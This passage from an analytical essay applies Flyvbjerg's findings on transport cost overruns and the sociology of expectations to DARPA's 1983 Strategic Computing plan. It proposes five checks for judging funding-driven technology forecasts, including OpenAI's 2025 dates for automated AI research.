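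The way governments choose projects can also cause overruns. Suppose engineers in two cities make honest cost estimates, with errors equally likely in either direction, and the government funds whichever project looks cheaper. It will tend to pick the one whose engineers guessed too low, so funded projects will run over budget on average even though nobody lied or was optimistic. This effect probably can't explain an average overrun of 45 percent by itself, but it could account for some of the bias.

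The comparison between road and rail projects is the closest thing to a test of how funding politics affects estimates. American states receive most of their highway money by formula, so a low estimate does little to win it. Rail projects more often have to compete for grants or win a public vote. Road projects exceeded their cost estimates by less than half as much as rail projects did, which would fit the idea that competition for money encourages low estimates. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues offer this explanation only as speculation, and rail projects may also be harder to build.

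Some promoters object to the comparison, saying that an estimate from the day of the decision is bound to be rough and that projects change afterwards. In Los Angeles, for example, planners added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences to a light rail line, which made it a different and more expensive project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that officials relied on the early estimate when they approved the project. They add that promoters sometimes leave out safety costs to get approval, then introduce them gradually. The reply is convincing for anyone deciding whether to fund a project, because a more accurate estimate can't help them if it arrives after the decision.

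### Promises as tools

Two sociological works, Harro van Lente's *Promising Technology* (1993) and a 2006 article by Mads Borup and colleagues, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, examine what promises about technology accomplish, whether or not they come true. A promise can attract money, bring in allies and coordinate the work of scattered groups. Once enough people accept it, it becomes a requirement that the researchers who welcomed it have to meet.

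In 1983, DARPA used the autonomous vehicle's planned dates to help present its case and to tell laboratories and companies what to prepare for. By 1985, engineers at Martin Marietta had to demonstrate a moving vehicle to reporters, whatever the state of vision research.

Borup and colleagues also write that people close to the research often know its weaknesses, while managers and sponsors one step away are more confident. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had described a similar pattern among people who worked on missile guidance. The pattern also fits the argument over the vehicle's milestones, in which Kelly was more confident than the vision researchers. A funder who talks only to a program's managers may therefore hear only from its most confident people.

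This approach explains why a public plan would contain dates even if nobody could calculate them. It is less useful to someone voting on the funding, because true and false promises can attract support equally well.

### How far the transport evidence applies to research

Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured each project against the forecast that decision makers had at the time, and research forecasts can be judged the same way. By 1987 the expert-system goal had shrunk from 30,000 rules to 10,000 or more, but anyone judging the 1983 forecast should use 30,000.

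Transport forecasts also often assume no accidents or delays. The Channel Tunnel's 1987 share prospectus suggested 10 percent as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. The World Bank found such estimates so common that it named the practice the EGAP principle, for "everything goes according to plan." DARPA's interlocking schedules had a similar weakness, because the vehicle could be finished on time only if its vision software and computers were too.

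Weak penalties for bad forecasts matter in both settings. Flyvbjerg and colleagues want financial, professional or even criminal penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors in estimates. Cooper planned to leave DARPA before the first AI objective fell due, so a missed date could do him little harm. But penalties for research forecasts could easily backfire, because forecasters would be safest promising only what already works.

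No one can convert a 45 percent cost overrun on a railway into years of delay for computer vision. A railway has a fairly clear purpose and its builders usually keep spending until it runs, whereas a research agency has a limited budget and gets whatever its researchers discover with it. Strategic Computing spent about $1 billion and ended, so its equivalent of an overrun was the vision system it never produced.

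Flyvbjerg and colleagues also reviewed cost data on several hundred other projects, including aerospace, weapons and information technology systems, and found them at least as prone to low estimates as transport projects. These projects are closer to DARPA's work, but engineers still knew how to start building most of them. A vision researcher in 1983 had no completed general-purpose vision systems to learn from. The argument that experienced forecasters must have known better is therefore weaker for AI than for railways.

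Research is also harder to score than a railway, where the final cost may be hard to find but everyone agrees on what to measure. Issues in Science and Technology notes that there are few ways to measure the success of a program with aims as mixed as Strategic Computing's, and that the relations between its goals had to shift as new problems appeared.

### The case for taking such dates seriously

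Dates make an agency accountable. If DARPA had promised only a better technology base, nobody could have said that computer vision was late. DARPA also described how it would test some of its promises. It planned to evaluate the pilot's associate by comparing mock combat with and without it on instrumented flight ranges. The associate apparently never got that far, but a member of Congress could have cited this commitment when asking for results. The loosely worded AI objectives were much less useful for this.

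A forecast that wins funding can also become more likely to come true, because the money pays for the research it predicts. DARPA subsidized MOSIS, a chip-making service that let researchers send in a design electronically and receive working chips within about two months for a few hundred dollars. *ARPA and SCI* puts its peak at 1,880 projects in 1989 and describes how researchers used it to build experimental parallel computers. In the invented example, a large budget might raise the starting chance of success from 30 to 50 percent. The fundraiser's announcement would then raise it to 56 percent, but most of the gain would come from the budget.

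*ARPA and SCI* concludes that an organization of DARPA's size generally can't make a technology work before its time. DARPA's money could help researchers build more parallel computers, but it couldn't guarantee that someone would discover how to make a computer understand an unfamiliar landscape.

People with a stake in a forecast also often know the most about its subject. In the invented table, the outsider who knows little is barely more useful than the expert seeking money (39 percent against 36). The people best placed to predict speech recognition in 1983 worked in laboratories that wanted DARPA contracts, such as Carnegie Mellon's. Someone who ignored them for that reason would have missed one of the program's successes. The ideal adviser is informed and has no stake in the outcome, perhaps an engineer from a neighboring field or a researcher who has left the laboratory.

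A program can also be worth its cost even if its forecast was wrong. DART, a system for planning military transport that came out of Strategic Computing, helped the Pentagon organize its logistics in the 1991 Gulf War. *ARPA and SCI* quotes a claim by Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, that DART repaid 30 years of the agency's AI spending within months. Because Reis ran the agency, his claim needs the same scrutiny as the 1983 plan. Salisbury argues that a program can produce some valuable results and still have failed.

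A valuable by-product also does not justify a misleading forecast. Some transport planners told Wachs that they kept estimates low to save public money, because contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that a low estimate can lead a government to fund a worse project over a better one. A research agency faces the same problem. If confident dates had drawn money toward general-purpose vision and away from speech, the plan could have done harm even though every dollar went to real research.

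### Five checks, tried on the 1983 plan

A reader can allow for the author's interest in winning funding without rejecting the forecast. The reader can make the following checks without special knowledge of AI, though some require access to people or papers.

The first step is to identify the audience for each passage. DARPA expected its readers to have different interests and advised them to read the sections that mattered to them and skim the rest. One passage promised that spinoffs from the program "will surge into our industrial community" and named the computer, automotive, aerospace and consumer electronics industries as beneficiaries. This would have appealed to members of Congress with factories in their districts, but DARPA attached no year or sum to it, so it was an argument for the program and had almost no value as a forecast. A chart telling engineers how fast a signal processor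 should run in 1986 deserved more attention, because they would have to build the machine.

The next step is to find the condition attached to the forecast. In the plan's introduction, DARPA imagined fully autonomous vehicles carrying out distant missions on land, at sea and in the air, "if the new generation technology evolves as we now expect." That condition is nearly circular, since it amounts to saying that the vehicles will be possible if the technology for them arrives. A useful condition is one that a reader can check, such as a budget of $150 million in fiscal 1986. DARPA also reserved the right to replace the land vehicle with an underwater one, which would have made some of the computer vision dates irrelevant. A reader should ask what happens to each date if the money falls short or the application changes.

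The third check is to separate what the author calculated from what the author assumed someone would invent. DARPA calculated, for example, that the computer for its planned expert system would have to apply 12,000 rules a second, which gave hardware designers a target. But someone also had to write the system's 30,000 rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the early 1970s, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules, according to a passage from Roland and Shiman's history quoted in *ARPA and SCI*. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,260 person-years, or nearly 13 years for 100 people doing nothing else. DARPA planned on communities of at least 100 people working for eight to ten years.

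MYCIN's rate was probably too pessimistic for 1983, because its builders had to work out their methods as they went along. Even so, the comparison shows why DARPA hoped for programs that could take in knowledge automatically from experts, text and data. DARPA had not calculated when those programs would exist. *ARPA and SCI* reports that the fast computers arrived, but expert systems did not scale up to use them. The calculated speed requirement for computer vision had the same limitation, because speed alone could not supply the missing software.

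Earlier drafts and private statements can show what the author left out. In the plan it published in October 1983, DARPA said it believed the program's goals were "achievable under the logic and methods of this plan." In a draft three months earlier, it had admitted that success would depend on technological breakthroughs. The published plan calls for "advances" instead, which makes the work sound more predictable. An outsider could not have compared the two versions in 1983, but a congressional committee could have asked DARPA for its drafts. At least one more draft survives in Edward Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford, a manuscript dated April 1983 and titled *DARPA Program in Strategic Computing and Survivability*.

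Earlier drafts are not always more candid than later ones. Kahn worded parts of his to please Cooper. Salisbury advises caution with all such documents and suggests that they contain more salesmanship as the price rises. A change between drafts is a reason to ask the author why, since the drafts alone may not explain it.

The last check is to look for outside forecasts and find out how independent they are. In its plan, DARPA referred readers to the Defense Science Board (DSB) panel on military uses of the new computers. Minutes of the DSB Task Force on Supercomputer Applications record that DARPA had requested the study, and that the panel's recommendations should "stand on their own merit." Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett later dissented, which suggests that some members took this seriously. The panel was less independent than its name implied, but it was still a better source than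 DARPA alone.

An outside endorsement may also address a technology's importance but not its timing, as the Defense Science Board's 1981 list of promising weapons technologies did. (Salisbury says AI ranked second on the list, while Roland and Shiman say machine intelligence ranked eighth.) A place on the list was a reason to fund AI, but it did not make any particular date for a battle management system more likely. The doubts Salisbury reports are a better check on the dates. Many observers questioned the ten-year schedule from the beginning, because one late component could delay everything that depended on it.

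### A present case

The same checks help with AI companies' forecasts today. In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI gains if customers and investors believe these dates, which is a reason to examine them closely but not evidence that they are wrong. OpenAI also knows more than outsiders about how its systems perform internally. The words "intern" and "researcher" are as vague as some of DARPA's objectives, so a reader should ask which tasks the system has to do and who will judge the results. If OpenAI runs the tests itself, outsiders need enough detail to repeat them. The 2028 goal may be easier to check from outside, because an automated researcher would have to produce results that other researchers accept.
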